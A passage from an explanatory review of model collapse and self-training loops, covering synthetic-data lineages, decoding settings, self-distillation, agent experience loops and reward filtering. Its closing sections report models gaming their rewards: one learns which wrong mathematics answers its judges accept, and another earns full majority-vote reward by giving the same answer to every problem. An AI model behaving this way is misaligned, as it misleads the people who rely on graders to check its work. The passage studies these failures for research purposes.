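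Something like this seems to have happened in Pythia. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text. Classifiers that used the whole dictionary did about as well as in the real-data lineage. Those limited to the one, two or five most useful entries did worse, even after the autoencoder's extra training. The information was still in the model but spread across more dictionary entries.

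Gemma showed no such lasting loss, and tests that switched off selected entries gave mixed results in both models. The evidence for spreading therefore comes from only one layer of one small model. Each lineage was a single training run, so the error bars cover only variation from the extra training of the autoencoders. The drift in Gemma's deeper layers and the growing perplexity gaps are more convincing because they are large and steady.

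### Temperature and decoding

Sampling settings can do as much damage as the synthetic text itself. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities 60% and 40%, and is trained each round on its own samples, drawn at temperature 0.7. Even with unlimited samples and perfect training, the likelier word rises to 64% after one round, 70% after two and 92% after five. Larger batches cannot prevent this, as with repeated self-distillation.

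Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, measured the effect in a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on three novels. Training data accumulated from round to round. Validation loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.0087 per round at temperature 0.7 and by about 0.0001 at 1.0. If those rates held for 100 rounds, perplexity would grow about 2.4-fold at 0.7 and by 1% at 1.0.

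This appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who accumulated data at a temperature of 0.3 and saw perplexity improve by the fourth model. Their runs may have been too short to show the harm, because three rounds at the LSTM's rate would add only 0.026 to the loss, and the extra training in their experiment lowered it by more than that. Without accumulation, loss had risen by 4.0 by the fourth model at temperature 0.3, compared with 0.58 at 1.0.

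To test their proposed remedy, which adds training on the model's own samples drawn at a higher temperature, Benati and colleagues also ran a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 15 rounds, but only at temperature 0.8. Perplexity reached about 1,960 without the remedy and 980 with it. Because there was no run at 1.0, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the temperature.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) provide a better comparison on larger models in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They repeated the WikiText-2 loop with GPT-2 and SmolLM2 under six decoding methods, replacing the data every round. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used, keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable. Top-k and nucleus sampling exclude the least likely tokens, then draw at random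 from the rest.

| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity at round 9 (29.3 at start) | SmolLM2 perplexity at round 9 (13.4 at start) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Top-k (50 tokens) | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Nucleus (95% of probability) | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| Temperature 1.0, no cutoff | 58.6 | 14.8 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did the most damage in both models, so the OPT-125M experiment probably exaggerates the damage ordinary sampling would do. Plain sampling at temperature 1.0 was almost harmless for SmolLM2 but the worst of the random methods for GPT-2. By round 9, GPT-2's text was slightly more varied but nonsensical, and its score for similarity to human writing had dropped from 90 to 7 out of 100. Temperature therefore matters a great deal, but 1.0 isn't safe for every model.

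### Shared random numbers

The random number generator can also cause a collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a developer gives vLLM one random seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch receives the same random draws at the same position. The tokens these draws favor then appear in many unrelated texts, and training makes those tokens more likely. If the next round reuses the seed, the draws favor the same tokens again, and they are selected by a wider margin.

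When Liu and Han reused a seed across texts, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. The share stayed above 0.99 when they used a separate seed for each text. Seven models from five families showed this contrast. Liu and Han filtered their data lightly, keeping half of 4,200 texts per round, but they used the same filter in both conditions.

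A shared random seed can't explain the OPT-125M results, since beam search uses no random draws, but it may affect other published work. In data released from an experiment with Gemma-2-27B, Liu and Han found one round in which three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. The experiment's code sent 64 identical prompts at a time with a shared seed.

Fixing the seeds did not stop all degradation. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and after three rounds their perplexity was between a third higher and about double. The other three became incoherent. By round 3, 93% of the samples from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols, yet its score for distinct phrases was still almost perfect. Perplexity and a comparison of meaning did detect the change.

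### The order of losses

Perplexity can improve while a model's predictions are already narrowing. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own text for ten rounds and measured the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of examples. Entropy began falling in the first round, going from 3.48 to 3.07 and then 2.64. Meanwhile, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 25.7 and then 23.0. At round 3 it was 25.2, still better than at the start. It then doubled in a single round and reached 208 by round 10.

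This fits the theory that variety declines first, but the run had no matched lineage, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the early changes. The early fall in entropy also poorly predicted how the run would end. In a variant that mixed in 10% real data, entropy dropped faster, to 1.69 by round 2, but recovered. Its perplexity never went above 34 and finished at 29.7.

### Scale and realism

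These loops are useful for finding causes because they leave out much of ordinary training. Gupte and colleagues used no real text in their synthetic lineage, since mixing it in would have made any change harder to attribute. Developers have no reason to train this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of human data as the standard protection against collapse, and the self-training methods that improve reasoning or code usually select which outputs to keep. The rates of decline measured in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how fast a commercial model would degrade.

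Most of the models had between 9 million and 4 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how size affects the damage. In the medical experiment, the larger model lost more relative to its control on most measures. In the experiment with matched lineages, the larger model lost less, but Gupte and colleagues trained it with a lower learning rate and a number format that can round small updates to zero. The larger model may have lost less because these settings limited how much it changed during training.

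## Experiments on repeated self-distillation

Developers use self-distillation because the first round often improves a model, and most published experiments stop after that round. In the few that continue, results range from lasting gains to collapse within three rounds.

### Five rounds on unfiltered programs

Long and colleagues published results for every round of their unfiltered coding loop, which started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They evaluated each round's model on 500 held-out tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

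To measure variety, they turn each program that passes its tests into a syntax tree, which records how its statements and expressions nest. They discard formatting and documentation text, and standardise the names of local variables where this is safe. Two programs count as the same if their trees match. Renaming a variable therefore doesn't create a new program, but replacing a loop with a call to Python's sum function does.

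The number of distinct trees depends on accuracy as well as variety, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce different correct programs. Long and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of distinct trees among a fixed number b of correct programs. If a share q of the correct programs has a given tree, that tree appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^b, and adding these probabilities over all trees gives the expected count. Suppose the correct programs for a task have two possible trees. If the model produces both equally often, four correct programs contain 1.88 distinct trees on average. If the split shifts to 90% and 10%, the average falls to 1.34.

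| Round | Pass@1 | Distinct correct programs in 16 samples | Distinct programs among 4 correct ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 37.9% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 3.81 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 39.2% | 3.63 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 3.37 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 40.8% | 3.19 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 41.3% | 3.09 | 2.75 |

In every round, pass@1 improved and variety fell. Pass@16 was 65.7% at the start and 65.6% at the end, so a developer tracking either metric would have missed the loss of variety. In the larger final test, with 64 samples per task, the number of distinct correct programs was 66.4% of its starting level.

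The loss was more visible on 200 introductory tasks from APPS, another coding benchmark, which were not used in the loop. Pass@1 barely changed, from 15.5% to 15.2%, but pass@16 fell from 41.5% to 35.5%. On a third benchmark, HumanEval+, both scores rose slightly.

Sampling settings probably explain part of the narrowing. The model wrote the programs it was trained on at temperature 0.8, with a cutoff on the least likely tokens. That temperature alone would turn a 60–40 choice between two tokens into 78–22 after five rounds.

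Long and colleagues also looped a version of the Apple recipe, which samples at temperature 1.5 with stricter cutoffs. Variety across 16 samples stayed at 93% of its starting level, compared with 77% for the plain loop, but pass@1 fell from 37.8% to 36.0%. The recipe produced no gain in any of the five rounds on this small model, although it had raised pass@1 by 13 points in a single round on Apple's much larger model.

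### Changing the model while it writes

Long and colleagues propose a remedy, SPECTRUM, that alters the model only while it writes training programs. Before each round, they run the same 50 reference solutions through the model and measure how strongly small changes to signals in two of its attention layers would affect its predictions of those solutions. Attention layers draw on earlier tokens to predict the next one.

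SPECTRUM leaves the most influential directions in these signals unchanged and weakens the others. It multiplies each direction by 1/(2 − μ), where μ is 1 for the most influential direction and 0 for one with no measured influence, so no direction loses more than half its strength. After generating the programs, the researchers restore the original weights and train on everything the altered model wrote.

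After five rounds, SPECTRUM had kept 89.9% of the starting variety. Its pass@64 was 72.6%, 2.2 points higher than with plain self-distillation (95% interval 0.4 to 4.2 points), or 11 more tasks out of 500. But its pass@1 was 40.3%, about a point lower than with plain self-distillation, though still higher than the starting model's.

The reference solutions alone don't explain the benefit, because a variant that used the same 50 solutions but deleted half of the directions kept only 65.5% of the variety. It is less clear whether SPECTRUM does more than make the output more random, since Long and colleagues didn't run a plain loop at temperature 1.0.

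The extra variety may also be fairly superficial, because differently structured programs can use the same algorithm. When Long and colleagues compared only the programs' control flow (the arrangement of loops and branches), they found no clear advantage over the variant that deletes directions. SPECTRUM also didn't prevent the loss on APPS, where its pass@16 was 34.0%. Each method had a single training run, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test tasks.

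### Agents trained on their own deployments

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposed a training loop (OEL) for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The developer deploys the model, extracts lessons from its attempts, trains it to act as though it had those lessons in its prompt, and deploys it again. The paper calls this a "virtuous cycle" because a better model should produce more useful lessons.

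In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran OEL for three rounds and found that the gains rarely lasted. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and TextCraft (crafting items from ingredients). After each attempt, the model summarised what had worked or gone wrong. A frozen copy of the model, with the summary in its prompt, then acted as the teacher. They trained the student, without the summary in its prompt, to match the teacher's token probabilities more closely. At the end of each round, the trained student became the starting point for both teacher and student in the next.

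The experiments also included an offline version of SDPO, a related method. The offline version reuses responses that the model wrote at the start of the round, whereas OEL has the current student write new ones at every update. The table gives success rates without summaries after rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Model and tasks | Start | SDPO, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | OEL, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
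| 4B, familiar ALFWorld | 40.1% | 52.3 / 53.4 / 58.9 | 54.9 / 56.5 / 47.4 |
| 4B, unfamiliar ALFWorld | 39.6% | 44.8 / 50.5 / 44.3 | 47.1 / 46.1 / 38.5 |
| 4B, TextCraft | 61.3% | 62.7 / 64.7 / 60.3 | 62.0 / 54.7 / 43.7 |
| 8B, familiar ALFWorld | 49.5% | 71.4 / 72.1 / 61.2 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 58.3 |
| 8B, unfamiliar ALFWorld | 57.0% | 66.1 / 64.1 / 49.2 | 66.7 / 61.7 / 41.4 |
| 8B, TextCraft | 64.0% | 63.0 / 62.3 / 51.0 | 63.0 / 61.3 / 51.3 |

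On ALFWorld, the first round helped in every case, so a developer who evaluated only that round would have approved the method. By round 3, success was lower than after round 1 in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in five of them it was at least 7 points below the starting model. The larger model lost 25 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks between rounds 1 and 3 of OEL. Each figure averages three sampling seeds from a single trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Still, luck is unlikely to explain 11 declines out of 12.

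Jin and colleagues suspect that the model loses its ability to use summaries. It needs this ability when it becomes the next teacher, because a teacher that doesn't benefit from its extra information has little to teach the student. They tested this on 128 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with a fixed set of summaries. The starting model succeeded on 39.6% of the tasks without summaries and 49.2% with them. After three rounds of a modified OEL, it succeeded on 45.6% without summaries and 44.8% with them.

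They also suspected that OEL trains too much on unimportant steps. At many steps the summary hardly changes the teacher's predictions, so they tried training only on the 5% of steps where the change is largest. On unfamiliar tasks, this raised the smaller model's first-round success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but by round 3 its success had fallen to 37.8%.

The full ReSAIL method combines this selection with a penalty for changing how the model responds when it has a summary. It also gives equal weight to every attempt that contains selected steps. With the full method, success on the same tasks rose from 57.3% to 63.5% to 67.2%. Across all settings, third-round success averaged 22.5 points higher than with the original methods. In the setting where Jin and colleagues measured computing time, ReSAIL training took 23% more than OEL.

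One of their controls, which penalised changes in the model's behaviour *without* a summary, casts some doubt on the explanation about summaries. It reached 65.9% in round 3, almost as high as the full method, even though the model did worse with summaries than without them. So the model didn't need to use summaries well to avoid collapse over three rounds. Both penalties also limit how far the model can move in each round, which may explain most of the benefit.

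Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, saw a similar collapse in agents that answer questions by searching the web. Lessons tied to particular attempts (74% of these lessons contained a web address or domain) helped in the first round but then took the model below its starting level, while the benefit of general principles lasted longer.

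The timing of the lessons also mattered. In one version, the teacher had the same set of lessons throughout a task, and by round 3 the model gave premature answers 64% of the time. When a selector chose relevant lessons for each step, the rate was zero. Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4, wrote most of the lessons, so these loops were not entirely self-contained.

Chen and colleagues recommend having the teacher carry out tasks with the lessons in view and training the student on the teacher's actions. Jin and colleagues' results with EPD, which also trains on responses the teacher wrote with its summary in view, complicate this advice. The smaller model's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 43.2% after round 1 to 18.2% after round 3, the worst result in the comparison. But EPD's teacher only responded to stored situations, while Chen and colleagues' teacher carried out whole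 tasks. According to Jin and colleagues, only that teacher's successful attempts were used for training, and this filtering may explain the different results.

### Correct solutions that harm reasoning

Self-distillation can damage reasoning even when every training answer is correct. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. On 100 mathematics problems, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times. With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times.

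They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. A filter that checks only correctness would have accepted both training sets. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the starting model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on answers written with the solution in view scored 20.2%.

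Kim and colleagues argue that expressing doubt helps a model notice and repair its mistakes. A model that already has the solution skips those doubts, and a student that imitates its confident style can no longer recover from a wrong start. To test this, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that signal doubt. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the shorter answers may also have contributed to the lower scores.

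The damage also occurred when the teacher corrected the student's own attempts token by token. With the full solution as the hint, the same model's performance fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23, an easier competition set. Removing the long private reasoning from the hint made these drops smaller.

On chemistry questions, the same method improves accuracy while shortening answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the chemistry dataset's narrower coverage, since it has only six main question types and uses them for both training and testing. When they varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with 128 problems or fewer. Scores on unseen competition problems fell most in the runs with the fewest training problems.

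### How a correct example can narrow the output

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) explain why self-distillation can favour one correct method over another. In the version they study, the student writes several answers to a question, and the teacher sees one of the correct answers while guiding the student's other attempts.

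Suppose a model has two correct methods, A and B, and uses A three times as often as B. The teacher gives A a probability of 95% when shown an A example and 15% when shown a B example. Since the examples come from the student's own answers, three quarters of them use A. The student has to match both versions of the teacher at once. The distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from them is their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. In this distribution, A is almost six times as likely as B.

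In the general result, self-distillation multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(s/(1 + β)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here s is the average logarithm of the factor by which seeing an example changes that answer's probability, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ideal reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward would multiply the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at three to one. The proof assumes a fixed teacher, but the experiments used a running average of the student as the teacher.

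On four sets of science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, self-distillation had the higher average pass@1 (72.7% vs. 71.9%), but GRPO had the higher average pass@16 (83.6% vs. 78.7%). The gaps were larger for Olmo-3-7B, with self-distillation 7 points ahead on pass@1 and 8.5 points behind on pass@16. These results, averaged over three training runs, compare two trained models with each other, so they don't show how much variety either lost during training.

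More varied examples didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task with several valid routes through a graph, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the teacher diverse correct routes from other models, but the student still used only a few of them. Average token entropy was also misleading. On the science questions, it was higher in the self-distilled models than in those trained with GRPO, even though drawing extra samples from them solved fewer new problems.

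### Loops that kept their gains

Sick and colleagues ran the longest loop of this kind without a collapse. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started at 37.5% on the MMLU exam and reached 47.7% after seven rounds. By round twenty it had stopped improving, but it still scored 46.2%.

The teacher had to change slowly. After each update, the new teacher was 95% the old teacher and 5% the current student. When the teacher instead copied the student immediately, the final score was only 38.1%. When the teacher changed even more slowly, taking 1% from the student per update, the final score was 45.2%.

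The averaging does little to keep the teacher near the starting model over a long run. After 100 updates at the 5% rate, the starting weights make up only 0.6% of the teacher. A bias in the same direction every round would still reach the teacher.

The loop also tolerated wrong answers well, because the teacher uses each generated answer as a hint and the student doesn't copy it directly. With the filters off and 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, the model still scored 40.8%. Training directly on those answers gave 33.1%, below the starting model's score.

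Still, when Sick and colleagues trained on three groups of topics at once, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.6% on MATH-500, a mathematics test that the topics didn't target. A developer who tracked only the targeted exams would have missed this loss. With a different mixture, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 64.1%.

In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also avoided harm with an averaged teacher. They gave it related examples and trained on the questions where the examples changed its answer most. Four models gained between 1.0 and 3.2 points on a 500-question test. But training lasted only 250 updates, and the teacher changed so slowly that the starting model still made up 29% of its final weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen over many rounds.

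### What separates harmful from harmless loops

The designs differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Length of training | Source of the training signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, plain loop | 5 rounds | the model's own programs | higher pass@1, a third less variety |
| Jin and colleagues, SDPO and OEL | 3 rounds | teacher with summaries, replaced every round | early gains, then usually a fall |
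| Kim and colleagues | one run | fixed teacher with the correct solution | large losses in mathematics |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | one run | averaged teacher with a correct example | lower pass@16 than GRPO |
| Sick and colleagues | 20 rounds | averaged teacher with a self-written answer | lasting gains on MMLU |
| Wang and colleagues | 250 updates | averaged teacher with related examples | small gains |

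The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study that change one feature. They show that slowing the teacher's updates, limiting changes in the student, and avoiding hints that remove the need to reason can all help, though none is guaranteed to work. Jin and colleagues kept the teacher frozen within each round, but the loop still collapsed after repeated teacher replacements. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used an averaged teacher, but their models still had less variety than those trained with GRPO.

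It is also unclear how quickly the teacher should be updated. Kim and colleagues found that a fixed teacher did better than one that mixed in 5% of the student's weights at each update, the rate that worked best for Sick and colleagues. The two results don't directly conflict, because Sick and colleagues used a different task and didn't test a fixed teacher. A fixed teacher, however, cannot improve from round to round.

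Task length badly confounds comparisons between the studies. Sick and colleagues scored MMLU by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, with no written reasoning. An ALFWorld agent may need up to 30 actions, so small errors matter much more. If each of 30 actions has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, the agent succeeds 74% of the time, and at 2% this falls to 55%. The same small change in a model could therefore have little effect on its MMLU score but greatly reduce its success rate on ALFWorld.

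The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Sick and colleagues generated 285 problems per round, or 5,700 over twenty rounds, while Long and colleagues trained on 4,656 programs in every round.

Some loops may look harmless only because nobody measured what the models lost. Sick et al. and Wang et al. judged their models by accuracy, but the plain loop of Long et al. also succeeded by that measure. To test whether an averaged teacher prevents collapse, researchers would need to compare it with a teacher replaced every round, using the same long tasks and number of updates, and measure variety as well as accuracy.

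## Experiments on loops that keep only rewarded or self-approved answers

Filtering seems like an obvious way to protect against collapse. Models trained on their predecessors' unfiltered text copy its mistakes, but a filter that keeps only correct answers would remove each mistake before the next model trains on it. That model would then learn from better data and should produce better data itself.

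Many current loops filter answers through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. Bad answers should earn little reward and so have little influence. Because the model writes new answers for every update, each update is in effect a very short round of training on its own outputs, and a fault can spread through hundreds of these rounds in a single run.

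### Keeping only correct answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human solutions, then had each model write 50 answers per question and checked the final answers against a key. One version of the loop trained only on the correct answers. Another used DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to make the correct one more probable relative to the wrong one. A third alternated between the two.

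Pass@1 rose on all four benchmarks. Llama-2-7B's score on grade-school mathematics, for example, rose from 41.6% to 53.9% in five rounds. Scores usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

Other abilities declined while pass@1 was still rising, which Wu and colleagues called self-improvement reversal. Mistral-7B's correct and wrong answers both became less varied in wording, meaning and equations under all three methods. After training on grade-school problems, the versions that trained directly on correct answers did worse on algebra problems from a harder benchmark. DPO alone raised the overall algebra score, but it widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels.

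Wu and colleagues also collected the problems that the first fine-tuned model had failed and a later model solved. The first model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. Training had mostly made answers that the first model could already produce more likely, as the theory of sharpening predicts. The way the problems were selected explains part of this result, because any small change in a model's weights can make it solve a problem it had almost solved before.

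### Rise and fall under a pass/fail reward

The most dramatic reported collapse under an external grader is in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study from Meta. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests. In one 200-step run, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end.

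The main experiments ran ten campaigns of 20 steps, each continuing from the one before. In the larger model, the score fell by an average of 17.6 points from its peak to the end of a campaign, and on average 78% of the fall came in a single step. Lin defined the onset of collapse as the first step after the peak at which the score was below 30% of the peak. On average, this was about step 17, although one of the paper's charts gives 15.6. A check that compares the peak with the final score can run only after the campaign ends, which is too late to stop the fall.

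Lin tried remedies at several points in the loop. Penalising KL divergence from an earlier model did not help, and all six 50-step campaigns with this penalty ended between 0% and 10%. A system called CARE reviewed each campaign after it ended, chose which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to continue from, and shortened the next campaign if it detected a collapse. Early stopping started the next campaign from the best checkpoint and ended it three steps after the step at which the previous one had peaked. Lin also replaced REINFORCE with GRPO, which compares each program's reward with the average for the same problem. The table gives the larger model's pass@1 after ten campaigns.

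| Training method | Control | Final pass@1 (95% interval) | Seeds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE | none | 11.8% (5.2 to 18.3) | 5 |
| REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8% (2.8 to 27.3) | 5 |
| REINFORCE | early stopping | 22.2% (14.1 to 28.0) | 3 |
| GRPO | none | 20.7% (15.7 to 25.1) | 5 |
| GRPO | CARE | 20.4% (10.9 to 28.6) | 5 |
| GRPO | early stopping | 17.0% (0.0 to 28.1) | 3 |

GRPO left the fall in scores within a campaign almost unchanged, at 16.5 points, but scores did not drift down from one campaign to the next. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped two of the three seeds, but the third dropped from about 33% to zero in the last campaign. In the smaller model, CARE did best, ending at 9.5%, against 4.9% for plain REINFORCE (95% interval for the difference 0.4 to 8.9 points).

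The grader in these experiments ran the programs, so a model could not earn a reward by writing code that only looked right. If the falls are real, a true reward does not by itself prevent collapse. But Lin measured each step with 16 attempts at a single randomly chosen problem, so the score could vary a lot even if the model did not change. For example, the score of an unchanging model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest would almost certainly peak at 100% over 20 steps, while its last score would average 25%. Lin's campaign peaks average only 34%, which suggests some smoothing, but the highest of 20 noisy averages still overstates how good the model was.

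Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The same checkpoint scored 0% at the end of one campaign and 63% at the start of the next. Lin also trained for 20 more steps from two points in the long run, its peak at step 50 and its collapsed state at step 150. Scores during those steps averaged 27% from the peak and 24% from the collapsed state.

It is even unclear whether the chains made the model worse. Lin gives 25% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which is higher than every result in the table. But three uncontrolled chains of five campaigns scored 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% on a different set of problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the jump. Lin's study is a reason to watch loops with a correct grader, but it is weak evidence about how far or how suddenly they collapse.

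### Rewarding the majority answer

When there is no test suite or answer key, a majority vote among the model's own answers can determine the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on held-out competition problems as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers.

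On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, held-out accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with the true answers kept improving accuracy after that point. As accuracy collapsed, the voted reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

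*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. If a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over enough samples will pick the wrong one, and training will then drive the probability of the right one towards 0. This makes the early success of voting hard to explain, since many of the labels are wrong.

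In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trace the limited damage from wrong labels to how training combines prompts. Each step sums the adjustments from many prompts and applies the total to one set of weights. With 64 to 128 prompts per step, a prompt's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. If the errors from 100 prompts push in unrelated directions, their sum is about 10 times the size of a single error, while an adjustment shared by all 100 prompts adds up to 100 times its size.

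In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote labels and true labels produced updates in the same average direction, within measurement error. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and they estimated that the update from majority-vote labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. When they reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, the measured direction stayed the same. In theory, reversing 30% at random shrinks the average update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When they instead reversed the same share systematically, penalising long correct answers and rewarding short wrong ones, the direction no longer matched that of the true rewards.

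This fits the collapse on DAPO, where the model gave the same answer to every problem, an error that all prompts share. The result doesn't show that voted labels are equivalent to true ones over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from voted and true labels agreed at every checkpoint they examined, but the model trained on true labels ended with more accurate majority answers on held-out problems.

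Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to use a small labelled sample to choose when to stop training. A sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough because accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set. Another was to take all the labels from the starting model's votes and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and reached similar accuracy, probably because the labels could no longer move towards a stock answer. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. The last two methods don't need an answer key, since difficulty can be measured by the size of the majority.

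A continuing supply of new problems may make collapse more likely. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 competition problems, it settled on one answer to each and its accuracy held up. Once all the samples agree, every answer earns the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. Self-play loops such as R-Zero, whose accuracy declined over fifteen rounds, keep generating new problems and so never reach the point where all the samples agree.

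### Filtering the questions

Self-play also needs a filter on questions, because a model can write ones that have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output. A gate admitted a program to the training set only if it ran and produced the same output twice. They rewarded each prediction either for matching the real output or according to how many of the model's 16 predictions agreed with it. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number result.

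| Reward for predictions | Gate | Python accuracy (14% at start) | Artificial-language accuracy (53% at start) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Real output | on | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| Real output | off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the gate on, even the agreement reward worked well. Without it, accuracy in Python fell below 1% whatever the reward. Under the agreement reward, bad data earned high rewards, contrary to expectation, because the model reached agreement most easily on ambiguous programs. Using the real output as the reward failed in Python because some programs printed different results on different runs, so there was no stable answer to learn. In the artificial language, where a program's output cannot vary between runs, the real output prevented a collapse even without the gate.

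Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested. This probably doesn't hold for longer runs or other tasks. The DAPO problems all had definite answers, and the majority-vote reward still led to collapse. Their runs lasted at most 700 steps on small batches, so the gate may only have delayed collapse.

They also tested a leaky gate, which let through some of the programs that failed the check, using the agreement reward. When the gate let through 5% of those programs, the gap between agreement and true accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 points, while held-out accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. When it let through 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.4%, but a broader average that included other kinds of test was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. A developer who watched only that average would have missed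 the almost complete loss of the skill being trained.

Each setting appears to be a single run, and the results for small leaks conflict. A 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, but when Pu and colleagues introduced it after 150 clean steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% without the leak.

### A judge that accepts more and more wrong answers

A model's accuracy can also fail to improve while its own judge accepts more of its answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its answers without seeing an answer key. DPO then raised the probability of the accepted answers relative to the rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while accuracy in a hidden check against the key went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over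 three training runs. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

Zhou traced the change to the answers. The original judge, kept frozen, accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterward. A model can therefore learn which mistakes a grader accepts even when the grader is frozen. A control that rewarded matches with the answer key left acceptance almost unchanged and raised accuracy by about 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the rise in acceptance.

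Using other models as judges gave only partial protection. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama model rose from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma model from 76% to 92%, although neither had taken part in the training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

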